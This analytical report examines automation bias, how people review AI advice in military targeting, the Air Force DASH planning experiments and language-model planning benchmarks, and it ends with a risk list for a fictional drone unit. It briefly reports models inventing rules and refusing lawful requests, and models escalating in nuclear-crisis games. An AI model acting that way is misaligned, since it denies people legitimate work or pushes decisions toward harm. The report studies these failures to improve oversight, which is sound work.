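Before Maven had the new functions, staff who expected it to detect stale intelligence were mistaken about what it did. Now they have a reason to expect it, so a target without a flag may look safer than it is. If the software reads only the databases connected to it, it could still miss a note like the one from 2019 that is stored in another tool. The military could test this by planting old records of buildings that have since become schools or clinics, starting with the Minab record as it stood on 27 February. For some of the records, the correction would be stored in an unconnected system. The test would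 count how many records Maven flags and how many of the others the reviewers catch.

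## Experiments on whether people correct a machine's mistakes

In simpler tests of whether people catch a machine's errors, researchers set a task with a known answer, add advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how often people follow it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a test of this kind with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

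### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They had to identify each aircraft by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each. In the harder rounds, at least one of these features was completely hidden.

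After giving a first answer, participants saw a line of text presented as advice from a team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The team member was described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being in training. Chance determined whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. In about one in nine rounds, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

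When the advice contradicts the first answer, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Participant switches | Participant keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Horowitz and Kahn mostly analysed how often people switched their answers, whether or not the advice was right, so a higher rate means more reliance on the adviser but not necessarily more mistakes. Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. If the advice was right half the time, it contradicted the first answer in about half of those rounds, so people switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

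Participants' reliance on the algorithm depended on how much they knew about AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index combining quiz answers, familiarity and experience. People at the bottom of the index switched their answers about 20% of the time after advice from the algorithm. The rate peaked at 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

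The right-hand end of that curve is uncertain because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants got both quiz questions completely right, and a low switching rate could mean either good judgement or stubbornness. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly during practice. Among those with little AI background, only about half of the switches that changed the result turned a wrong answer into a right one, so the advice did not help them on balance. The share was nearly 70% among those with the most background.

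Difficulty and the adviser's described competence had smaller effects. People switched three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and less than two points more often when the adviser had supposedly finished testing and training. They followed a fully trained human more readily than a fully trained algorithm, but preferred the algorithm when both were still in training. People with a general distrust of AI took little notice of how well tested the algorithm was. Telling operators that a system has passed its tests may therefore have little effect on those who distrust AI.

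### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

The cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%).

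The two sets of figures seem to differ mainly in which rounds they count. The lower percentages are based on 1,592 civilian trials. That is close to the total number of easier rounds with advice from the algorithm, which is about 1,580 (702 civilians with five rounds each, about 45% of them with advice). The lower percentages therefore apparently include rounds in which the advice was right. The adjusted figures cover only rounds with wrong advice, so they are more useful for a risk register, where a planner wants to know what people do when the machine is wrong.

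Both comparisons suggest that cadets made this mistake about half as often. The size of the gap is much less certain because the cadets made only 20 such errors. In a second version of the analysis, the gap is 10.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 3 to 18 points.

Even the adjusted figures leave out people who misidentified the aircraft, received the same wrong answer from the algorithm and kept it. They did not switch answers, so the experiment did not count this as automation bias. In a targeting cell, a machine that reinforces an analyst's mistake could be just as dangerous as one that leads the analyst to abandon a correct judgement.

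Algorithm aversion was almost identical in the two groups, at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people were far more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice is doubtful. If the advice was right in half of the civilians' trials, they "rejected" correct advice about nine times out of ten. Many of them must already have had the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

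The cadets did respond sensibly to evidence about the adviser, switching in 8.5% of cases when it had finished testing and training and in 4.6% when it had not. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference. Overall switching rates are higher in the paper's tables than in its text, but the cadets switched less than the civilians in both.

### Did training make the difference?

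In its headline on the experiment, Defense One (2026) concluded that *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI*. West Point does teach cadets about AI and about making decisions with machines. But the researchers did not train some cadets and leave others untrained, so they can't tell what the teaching achieved.

The groups differed in many other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. West Point selects its students, and 59% of the cadets had a scientific or technical education, compared with 36% of the civilians. The cadets were also volunteers, offered a very small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of the 529 invited finished the survey.

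The practice rounds suggest another explanation. Cadets got 77% of them right and civilians 52%, barely better than chance, even though there was no time limit. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The adjusted analysis controls for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill or effort.

That analysis also gives little evidence that knowing about AI protected the cadets. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for AI background, and background did not predict who made the mistake. The cadets may instead have tried harder. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern across other experiments. Several studies that reported automation bias used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. Experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs showed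 much weaker bias, or none.

A medical trial tested doctors who had already received AI training. According to a newsletter summary by Patel, half of them could consult error-free suggestions from ChatGPT, while the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. The doctors were free to ignore the suggestions, so their training did not fully protect them from bad advice. The training may still have helped, but the trial could not test this because every doctor had received it. The trial also does not show how much of the gap came from wrong suggestions misleading the second group and how much from correct ones helping the first. A third group without ChatGPT would have helped to separate these effects.

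A military could test the effect of training more directly than most employers could. Kahn points out that armed forces have unusual control over how they train and test the people who use their systems. A unit could train a random half of its operators, give everyone the same test, and then train the rest. Until someone does this with serving operators, a register should list training as a plausible safeguard without assigning it a percentage from the West Point study. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

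The aircraft task also involved no danger, tiredness or queue of other work. It could not reveal errors of omission either, like those reported before the Minab strike, because no participant had to notice something the adviser had failed to mention.

### When the advice is to attack

Approving a strike may differ from identifying an aircraft on a screen. An experiment called "Black Box Warfare" tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a real targeting aid. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes less readily when the information came from a decision-support system than when it came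 from human officers. The gap disappeared when participants received more detail.

This is useful evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But people can approve fewer of a machine's targets without catching its errors. The participants may have trusted the machine too little, the human officers too much, or both. A reviewer who rejected one in three recommendations at random would seem sceptical but would protect civilians only by chance.

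*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments that did measure accuracy. Participants in a simulation identified enemies and civilian allies, then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. Listening to it reduced their accuracy by about 20%. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. These findings fit with the Israeli result, because people can be wary of a machine's advice to harm someone and still follow enough random advice to become less accurate.

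Officers could behave differently again in a real campaign. Reports from Gaza claimed that Israeli officers took as little as 20 seconds to approve targets suggested by Lavender, software that searched databases for suspected fighters. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the risk came from an order rather than the officers' psychology. A survey of individual officers would not detect it, because following a rule to trust the machine isn't automation bias.

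Explanations are also a less certain remedy than the Israeli experiment suggests. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The content of the explanation probably matters a lot. A link to yesterday's picture of a building gives the reviewer something to check, but a paragraph arguing that the building is a naval store, based on the same outdated record as the recommendation, only makes the mistake more persuasive.

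### Time pressure

Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on a machine. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) describes an experiment in which pathologists made a judgement, saw an AI's advice and could then change their judgement. The advice led them to correct 29 mistakes and to overturn 38 judgements that had been right. When wrong advice misled them, they moved closer to it under time pressure, with an average reliance score of 0.65 compared with 0.58 without time pressure, where 1 means adopting the advice completely.

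The number of overturned judgements was too small for a proper statistical test. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which also studied pathologists, did find a statistically significant rise in dependence on AI advice under time pressure. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree, and that some found people relied on automation less when time was short. One possible reason is that reading advice takes time, so a rushed person may ignore it.

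A planner therefore shouldn't assume that time pressure always makes people accept the machine's output. An analyst with a full queue might approve or dismiss every alert, depending on which is quicker, and that could depend on the screen layout. If approving an alert takes one click and dismissing it requires a written reason, a hurried analyst has an incentive to approve.

### Why a better machine's errors can be harder to catch

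A reviewer learns from experience how often checking a machine's output turns up an error. Reviewers keep looking if the machine is wrong every few minutes, but after a month without errors, checking feels like wasted effort, and they may not be watching closely when the next error comes.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how quickly this trust can develop. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the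 experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to their trust.

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. The group with the worse AI spent more time on each résumé and was less likely to accept the recommendation automatically. The effect might be weaker in a military unit, because an officer who skims a target file risks much more than a recruiter who skims a résumé, though military reviewers may have far less time.

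Paying attention may not be enough to catch a machine's mistakes, because people miss things more often when they are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. The same happens when people check identities. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites an experiment in which people missed a quarter of mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatches, and nearly half when only 10% were. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also affected, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that much of the research has found the effect difficult to reduce.

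A more accurate machine makes fewer errors, so it could cause this problem even for a conscientious reviewer. The remaining errors may also be the hardest to recognise, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. If a good classifier still labels a lorry as a tank, the lorry may well look like a tank to a person too.

A more accurate machine can still be the safer choice for a military, even if reviewers become less careful. Suppose a system makes 10 errors per 100 cases and reviewers catch 80% of them, leaving 2. An improved version makes only 2 errors, but the reviewers have relaxed and catch 20%, leaving 1.6. The new version is safer, though by much less than the fivefold reduction in the machine's errors. If it made 3 errors, 2.4 would get through, and the upgrade would make the whole process slightly worse.

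*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70 to 75% of the time may be worse than no aid, because people keep using it to save effort. Project Maven's reported accuracy in snow was far below that range.

### The arithmetic of human review

If a machine errs in a share *e* of cases and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, the share of cases with an uncaught error is *e* × (1 − *c*). If the machine makes 5 errors per 100 cases, 1 remains when reviewers catch 80% of them and 4 remain when they catch 20%.

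Even careful reviewers can catch only 20% of a machine's errors if they lack the information to detect the rest. Suppose the machine makes 5 errors per 100 cases, of which 4 come from an out-of-date record and 1 is visible in the picture on the reviewer's screen. A perfectly careful reviewer who has only that record and that picture will catch the visible error and miss the other 4. Additional reviewers with the same material will miss the same 4. Two reviewers would leave only 0.2 errors per 100 cases if each caught 80% of errors and their chances of catching an error were independent.

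| What happens to the machine's 5 errors per 100 cases | Share stopped | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer has time and a separate source | 80% | 1 |
| Two such reviewers work independently | 96% | 0.2 |
| One reviewer sees the same faulty data as the machine | 20% | 4 |
| Three reviewers see the same faulty data | 20% | 4 |
| One reviewer spots 80%, but a superior overrules half of the objections | 40% | 3 |

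It would be optimistic to assume, without testing, that people catch 80% of errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some of which contained planted errors. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. At that rate, more than 3 of the 5 errors would get through. Writing to a patient is very different from approving a target, but the doctors were experts, and checking drafts is ordinary work for them.

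Reviewers can also overturn correct outputs. If they wrongly reject 2% of the machine's 95 correct answers, they add 1.9 mistakes. Reviewers who also catch 80% of the machine's 5 errors remove 4, which reduces the total number of mistakes from 5 to 2.9. If they catch only 20%, they remove 1, and the total rises to 5.9.

The review can still be useful. Wrongly rejecting a lawful target may lose an opportunity or expose friendly troops to attack, while wrongly approving a strike on a school can kill children. A register should therefore count the two kinds of mistake separately rather than combining them into one accuracy figure.

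### What a risk assessor should measure

A unit can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors in an exercise and counting how many they find. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because people who see a mistake in every second file will look harder than they do at work. The test therefore needs many cases. At 5 errors per 100 cases, a unit needs 400 cases to include 20 planted errors. If reviewers catch 16 of the 20, the best estimate of the catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Reviewers would then miss between 0.3 and 2.2 errors per 100 cases. The register should give that range and the number of planted errors used to estimate it.

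Knowing the average time available per case is not enough, because a reviewer may spend an hour on one file and ten seconds on each of the next thirty. The unit should measure the catch rate at the pace it expects on its busiest day, with tired people and the usual interruptions. Suppose reviewers have enough time for 60% of cases and catch 80% of the errors in them, but rush the other 40% and catch only 20% of the errors there. Their overall catch rate is 56%, and 2.2 of the 5 errors remain. During the opening strikes on Iran, the rushed share may have been much larger.

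**Independent information.** *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how much looking things up helps a reviewer catch errors, although the reviewer was an AI model, not a person. The model checked drafts about company finances and could look up individual lines in the original statements. It caught none of the planted errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each result rests on only 25 faulty drafts. People may choose less well what to look up, or notice things that a model misses, but neither people nor models can confirm a figure without something to compare it with. For a target file, the assessor should list every source the reviewer can open and cross out those the machine has already used. If none are left, the reviewer can still catch a slip in reasoning or a mistyped coordinate, but not an error in the shared data.

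Participants in the aircraft experiments could change an answer with one click, and no commander was waiting for it. An analyst who rejects a machine's answer in a real operation may have to delay a strike, contradict a senior officer and explain the decision afterwards. To check whether reviewers have the authority to refuse, the unit should record how often they object, how often the objection stops the action, and how long that takes. An exercise can test this too, if the person playing the commander challenges a correct objection.

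Some of this evidence may already be in the unit's logs. If reviewers have approved 1,000 recommendations in a row and tests suggest that the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, about 50 of those approvals were probably wrong.

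## Language models as planning aids: the US Air Force's team experiments

Most of the reviewers in those experiments judged one answer at a time, whereas a military planner has to judge a whole plan, in which the aircraft, fuel, timing and rules of engagement must all fit together. Since April 2025, the US Air Force has tested software that helps with such plans in a series called DASH, or Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Officers have mentioned language models as a possible source of errors but have not identified which tools used them. DASH therefore provides evidence about fast planning software in general, and separate studies cover particular language models.

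### Two weeks in Las Vegas

Most participants are air battle managers, who decide which aircraft, sensor or weapon should deal with each problem in a fight. Each DASH experiment lasts about two weeks. Companies and a team of military programmers write software for one kind of decision, test it in a simulated battle with unclassified data, and revise it as the battle managers give feedback.

At the first DASH, in April 2025, four companies and one military team worked with American and Canadian battle managers. Their software had to recommend which actions were possible, permissible and desirable, from attacking something to rescuing or resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that crews worked through one scenario without the software and then a similar one with it. With the software, they made decisions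 seven times faster on average. The software answered more than twice as many problems as people alone, produced three times as many valid solutions, and made errors "on par with human error". Because crews always used the software second, practice may explain part of the sevenfold gain, but probably not most of it.

That summer, DASH 2 involved six companies and a military team. Their tools ranked the weapons available to destroy a given target. One airman said this took about ten minutes without help, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software took less than ten seconds, and that two of the tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem,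 far more than anyone could read, so the battle managers depended on the software's ranking as well as its solutions.

Reports of the speed-up differ widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference, because people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. The 400-fold figure counts every extra plan as a gain in speed, which is generous because a commander may need only one.

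DASH 3, in September 2025, added British participants and harder problems. Crews had to plan airstrikes, move aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

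| Experiment | People alone | Software's own output | People using the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Baseline | Three times as many valid solutions, errors on par with people's | Decisions seven times faster |
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, and one tool about 70% valid | Faster, but no share of workable plans given |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes, 48% workable | Under a minute, 97% workable for the best tool | No share of workable plans given |

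The last column has the biggest gap. The Air Force intends people and software to work as a team, but it has not published how many of the final plans they produce together would have worked.

### Behind the 97%

The DASH 3 comparison is between the best of several tools and people in general. Henley gives no figure for the other tools and does not explain who judged the plans, what made a plan viable, or how many plans the percentages cover. One failure in 33 plans and 30 failures in 1,000 would both give 97%, but the second result would be much stronger evidence.

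In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund described other limits of the experiment. The organisers had deliberately taken the crews "outside of their comfort zone", giving them an hour to solve problems that involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. Most of the participants had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had about 20 pages of background to read beforehand and often forgot or misremembered details under pressure.

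The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets in the same material and translated the written parts into a form its software could use. In a real operation, someone would have to repeat this work every time the information changed, and the software's time of under a minute probably doesn't include it.

These conditions make 48% a poor estimate of how well an experienced staff plans a familiar mission. The figure is still relevant, because tired or junior people do face unfamiliar problems in war, and people do make mistakes such as forgetting a missile's range. However, Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

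### Plans that look right but won't work

Major General Robert Claude said after DASH 2 that the machine-made plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose a suitable sensor for the weather. Reviewers are more likely to miss errors like this than obvious ones. They might approve a plan that has the right aircraft, route and timing but relies on a camera that can't see through cloud.

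At DASH 2, a single change to the algorithm in one company's tool would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. At least two-thirds of the tool's invalid recommendations therefore had a common cause. Several options on the same list could easily fail together, so a long list may offer much less choice than it seems to.

Language models make infeasible plans too. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Models did worst when one side was more than three times as strong as the other. Some withdrew too early, while others proposed aggressive manoeuvres that were infeasible given the balance of forces. On a scale from 0 to 1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 in evenly matched scenarios and 0.76 in these, while OpenAI's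 GPT-5.4 Pro scored 0.92 and 0.73. The drops are more informative than the exact scores because both models were among the three that did the grading, using checklists written by experts in military law.

### What the plan leaves out

An omitted constraint is harder for a reviewer to catch than a wrong sentence, because there is no text to question. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) measured omissions in mission analysis, the stage at which a staff works out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a plan. They gave 20 language models ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve incomplete and sometimes contradictory documents. Planning experts had listed 1,257 things a good brief should contain or avoid.

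The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of them right. Across the main group of 16 models, briefs included 58% of the necessary points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that required combining several facts, and 33% of those that a planner had to infer. The models were particularly weak at identifying what the commander would need to know before making later decisions. At least 60% of the missed points were absent from the briefs, and fewer than 2% were clearly wrong or unsupported.

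One brief by Claude Opus 5 shows how easy such a gap is to overlook. The brief cited a table that named seven partner governments, and did so three times, but referred to them only as "willing regional partners". The phrase is accurate and reads well, but an officer arranging permission to fly over those countries needs the names.

No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so the score of 62% does not show that the models are worse than people. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues estimate that a planning team would need a week or more to write each brief. Four qualified planners who graded a sample of the models' work agreed with each other only moderately, so a human brief might also fall well short of 100%. The models also had to keep to 3,000 words, which most likely kept them from including everything they could have. When the researchers removed the limit, GPT-6 Astra's weighted score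 rose by about 0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1.

Legal limits are among the more serious things to leave out. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 made a lawful recommendation in 92% of the places where a legal constraint applied, and GPT-5.4 Pro did so in 88.5%. Violations occurred mostly because the models failed to recognise the constraint. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored only 31%, and 7.5% after the researchers compressed it further. A unit that normally uses a large model might fall back on a small one when it loses its network connection. Its register should treat that as a change of system, even if the screen looks the same.

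Models can also add limits that do not exist. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of tests built on military doctrine, found that some models invented rules when asked to justify an action and that others refused lawful requests. Refusals can come without warning. In the *MA-Bench* tests, a content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1 mid-sentence in every brief on one crisis and in four of the five on another. A staff that relies on such a tool needs to be able to finish the work without it.

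A reviewer who starts by reading the machine's plan will mostly check what is in it. To find omissions, the reviewer can first list the limits that any plan must respect, such as fuel, weather, protected sites and permission to cross borders, and then check the plan for each one. Writing the list first keeps the plan's omissions from influencing it. This takes up some of the time the software saved, and the reviewer may still miss a limit that the model also omitted.

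### The same question, a different answer

A language model normally chooses each piece of text partly at random from the likely continuations, so the same question can produce different plans on different runs. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording or simply rerunning a simulated crisis changed the models' decisions. It also cites a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

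The choice of model also matters. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had leading models play 21 nuclear crises against each other, and they differed markedly in how far they escalated. None chose any of the concessions on the escalation ladder. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, and both times the game's rule for random accidents had escalated its choice. A nuclear crisis game is a poor guide to how a model would schedule tanker aircraft, but it shows that switching to another supplier's model could change the advice a commander gets.

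Variation between plans can be useful, since a staff usually wants several options. It becomes a hazard when an officer runs the question once and assumes the software would give the same plan again, or keeps running it until a preferred answer appears. A unit can test for variation by asking the same question ten times, with changes of wording that don't affect the meaning, and comparing the plans. If three of the ten send aircraft through an area that the other seven avoid, the unit should find out why. Ten matching plans can still all be wrong, because the faulty algorithm at DASH 2 could have repeated its mistake every time.

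### When one tool's output becomes the next tool's input

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three functions in a larger experiment called MASH. The first tool recommended what to do about a target, the second ranked the means of doing it, and the third added supporting aircraft and other help. The tools could come from different companies, and a program written by the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

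Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier. With the tool, the team finished five or six in that time. This is one team's account, and the team had gained a week's practice while the developers improved the software. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the data was still being analyzed. Neither report gives the share of plans that would have worked.

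That share matters more in a chain of tools, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, their mistakes are independent and nobody catches any, the chain is right 73% of the time. If each tool is right 97% of the time, a chain of three is right 91% of the time and a chain of ten 74%. These figures are too low if a later tool or a person catches some of the mistakes, but the input to a later tool often shows no sign of an error.

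An AI agent is software that carries out a series of steps by itself, using the result of each one to decide on the next. Suppose an agent is planning a supply convoy and reads that a bridge has "reportedly" been repaired. It records the bridge as open, chooses a route across it, calculates the fuel, and drafts a request for another unit to guard the road. The plan that reaches an officer no longer shows that the repair was only reported, and it looks well checked because the distances and fuel figures agree.

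Current models make the first mistake in that sequence. In the *MA-Bench* briefs, the section on known facts had the most errors of the kind the planners had warned against, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Models made these errors in 44% of the cases where they could have. The study tested single briefs, so it doesn't show how often an agent would carry such an error into a finished plan or notice it beforehand. MASH comes closer to testing this, but it had battle managers looking for faults and developers sitting behind them.

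The best time for a person to check the convoy plan is therefore before the agent chooses a route, while the list of assumed facts is still short. The agent should also keep each fact's source and certainty attached to it in every later step. Then, if the bridge turns out to be closed, the unit will know which calculations to repeat and which requests to withdraw.

An agent that can only draft the request for guards is much safer than one that can send it. Ohlund has said that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and should only prepare options for the commander who has that authority. An agent working for a battle manager should have no more authority than the battle manager does. The network should enforce this limit, because the agent could fail to follow an instruction in its prompt.

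### What the simulations leave out

The test runs at DASH 2 lasted 45 minutes, and crews at DASH 3 had an hour for their problems. Neither period was long enough to show whether people still check the software in the third week of a campaign, after several nights of poor sleep. According to Henley, crews came to trust the tools more during DASH 3. Without a measure of how many bad plans they caught, it is impossible to tell whether this was calibrated trust or the start of automation bias.

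An enemy who knew how the software ranked its options could also exploit it. If the software always preferred the shortest safe route, the enemy could make one route look safe and wait there. A scripted opponent would not learn to do this. The organisers have begun to make the problems less predictable. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH in which the rules of engagement changed during the simulation, but it gives no results for speed or quality. Ohlund has promised more ambiguous problems in which crews must weigh trade-offs.

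The data in the simulations were also far more orderly than those in the Minab target file. At DASH 3, people announced the effects of weather, for example by declaring an airfield closed. A tool can apply that announcement even if it can't interpret an uncertain forecast. Li and colleagues removed 20% to 80% of the sentences in their scenarios, or replaced facts with conflicting reports, and found that performance fell severely as information was removed. The Air Force could run a similar test by planting a few false fuel levels or outdated positions in the next simulation and counting how many reach the final plan.

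### Compared with whom?

Supporters can reply that human planners also forget constraints, misread reports and disagree with each other, so it would be a mistake to reject a tool for its errors if the staff it helps make more of them. DASH 3 supports this strong argument, since more than half of the people's plans failed. Ohlund also points out that "the computer does not forget", which is an advantage when there are 20 pages of missile ranges to remember.

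The argument is weaker when it treats equal error rates as equal risks. A planning tool may repeat the same mistake in every headquarters that uses it, just as a recognition error can recur on every drone running the same model. A tool that produces 30 times as many options at the same error rate also produces 30 times as many bad ones, although this matters only if someone chooses them.

Reviewing whole plans, like reviewing single answers, can do more harm than good when the tool is already very accurate. Suppose the best DASH 3 tool proposes 100 plans, of which 97 work. A crew catches all three bad plans but also wrongly rejects one in ten of the good ones, and it replaces each rejected plan with its own, which works 48% of the time. About 93 plans would then work, fewer than before the review. If only 70 of the tool's 100 plans worked, the same crew would raise the number to about 81.

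In these totals, a plan that wastes fuel counts the same as one that bombs a clinic. A fair trial would give the same problems to similar crews, some with the software and some without, and to the software alone. Judges would score each final plan without knowing who or what had made it, and would record how much harm each bad plan would have done.

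## A worked risk list for one fictional drone unit

The organisers of the Air Force's simulations could rerun a scenario when a plan failed, but a unit in the field has to list what could go wrong before it happens. Lantern Troop is one such unit. The troop and its people, road, software and figures are all fictional, but the methods for assessing its risks are real.

Lantern Troop flies an unarmed camera drone over 14 km of contested road to look for enemy supply lorries. A school bus and an ambulance use the same road. Software on the drone flags vehicles that look military, and an analyst checks each alert against the video. The commander then decides whether to keep watching, send a patrol or ask a nearby artillery battery to fire. The battery fires only at vehicles that have halted, usually in a lay-by near a farm.

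In a 12-hour shift, about 1,200 vehicles pass, of which 24 are military. The software flags 22 of those and 59 others, so the analyst gets about 80 alerts and spends about six minutes on each.

### What the unit must prevent

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way of finding hazards by examining the orders and information that pass between people and machines. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. The assessor decides which losses to prevent, draws a diagram of who controls what, finds the orders that could lead to a loss, and works out why someone might give them.

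An accident can happen while every part works, but older methods usually begin by asking which part could break. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed a dummy missile at the aircraft in front and fired. An antenna was in the dummy's path, so the software launched a live missile from a better position, as its designers intended. Apparently nobody involved in the test knew that the software could do this.

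Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more. Leveson developed the method, so this verdict is not neutral. But STPA suits a small unit because it covers people as well as equipment and can start from a rough sketch.

Lantern Troop's commander lists four losses:

- Civilians die or are injured, or the battery hits a protected site.
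- Friendly troops die or are injured.
- Enemy supplies get through because the unit missed them or reported them late.
- The drone injures someone or falls into enemy hands.

Without the third loss, the safest choice would always be to leave the drone on the ground.

The commander then writes down the hazards. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside it. They advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out broken parts and vague words such as "unsafe". Lantern Troop has three: the battery can fire at a place when nobody knows who is there now, the unit fails to report an enemy lorry in time, and the drone flies where nobody can control it. Snow belongs in the register as a condition that could cause a hazard, but it isn't a hazard itself because the unit can't prevent it.

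### Who tells what to whom

The commander's sketch of Lantern Troop has eight arrows, which also fit in a table.

| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Drone software | Analyst | Label, picture, position and time |
| Analyst | Commander | A confirmed report |
| Commander | Battery | A request to fire, or an order to cancel it |
| Commander | Pilot | Where to look next |
| Pilot | Drone | Route and camera direction |
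| Brigade headquarters | Commander | The list of protected sites |
| Outgoing analyst | Incoming analyst | Cases still open |
| Software supplier | Drone | New versions of the software |

The missing links are more useful for finding risks than the arrows. Nothing passes directly from the drone or the analyst to the battery, so if the video freezes, the battery finds out only if the commander tells it. The supplier's updates go straight to the drone, and nobody tells the analyst that the software has changed overnight.

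Leveson and Thomas also warn that control is different from obedience. The commander can order the battery to cancel, but the sketch doesn't show whether the order will arrive.

### What may change

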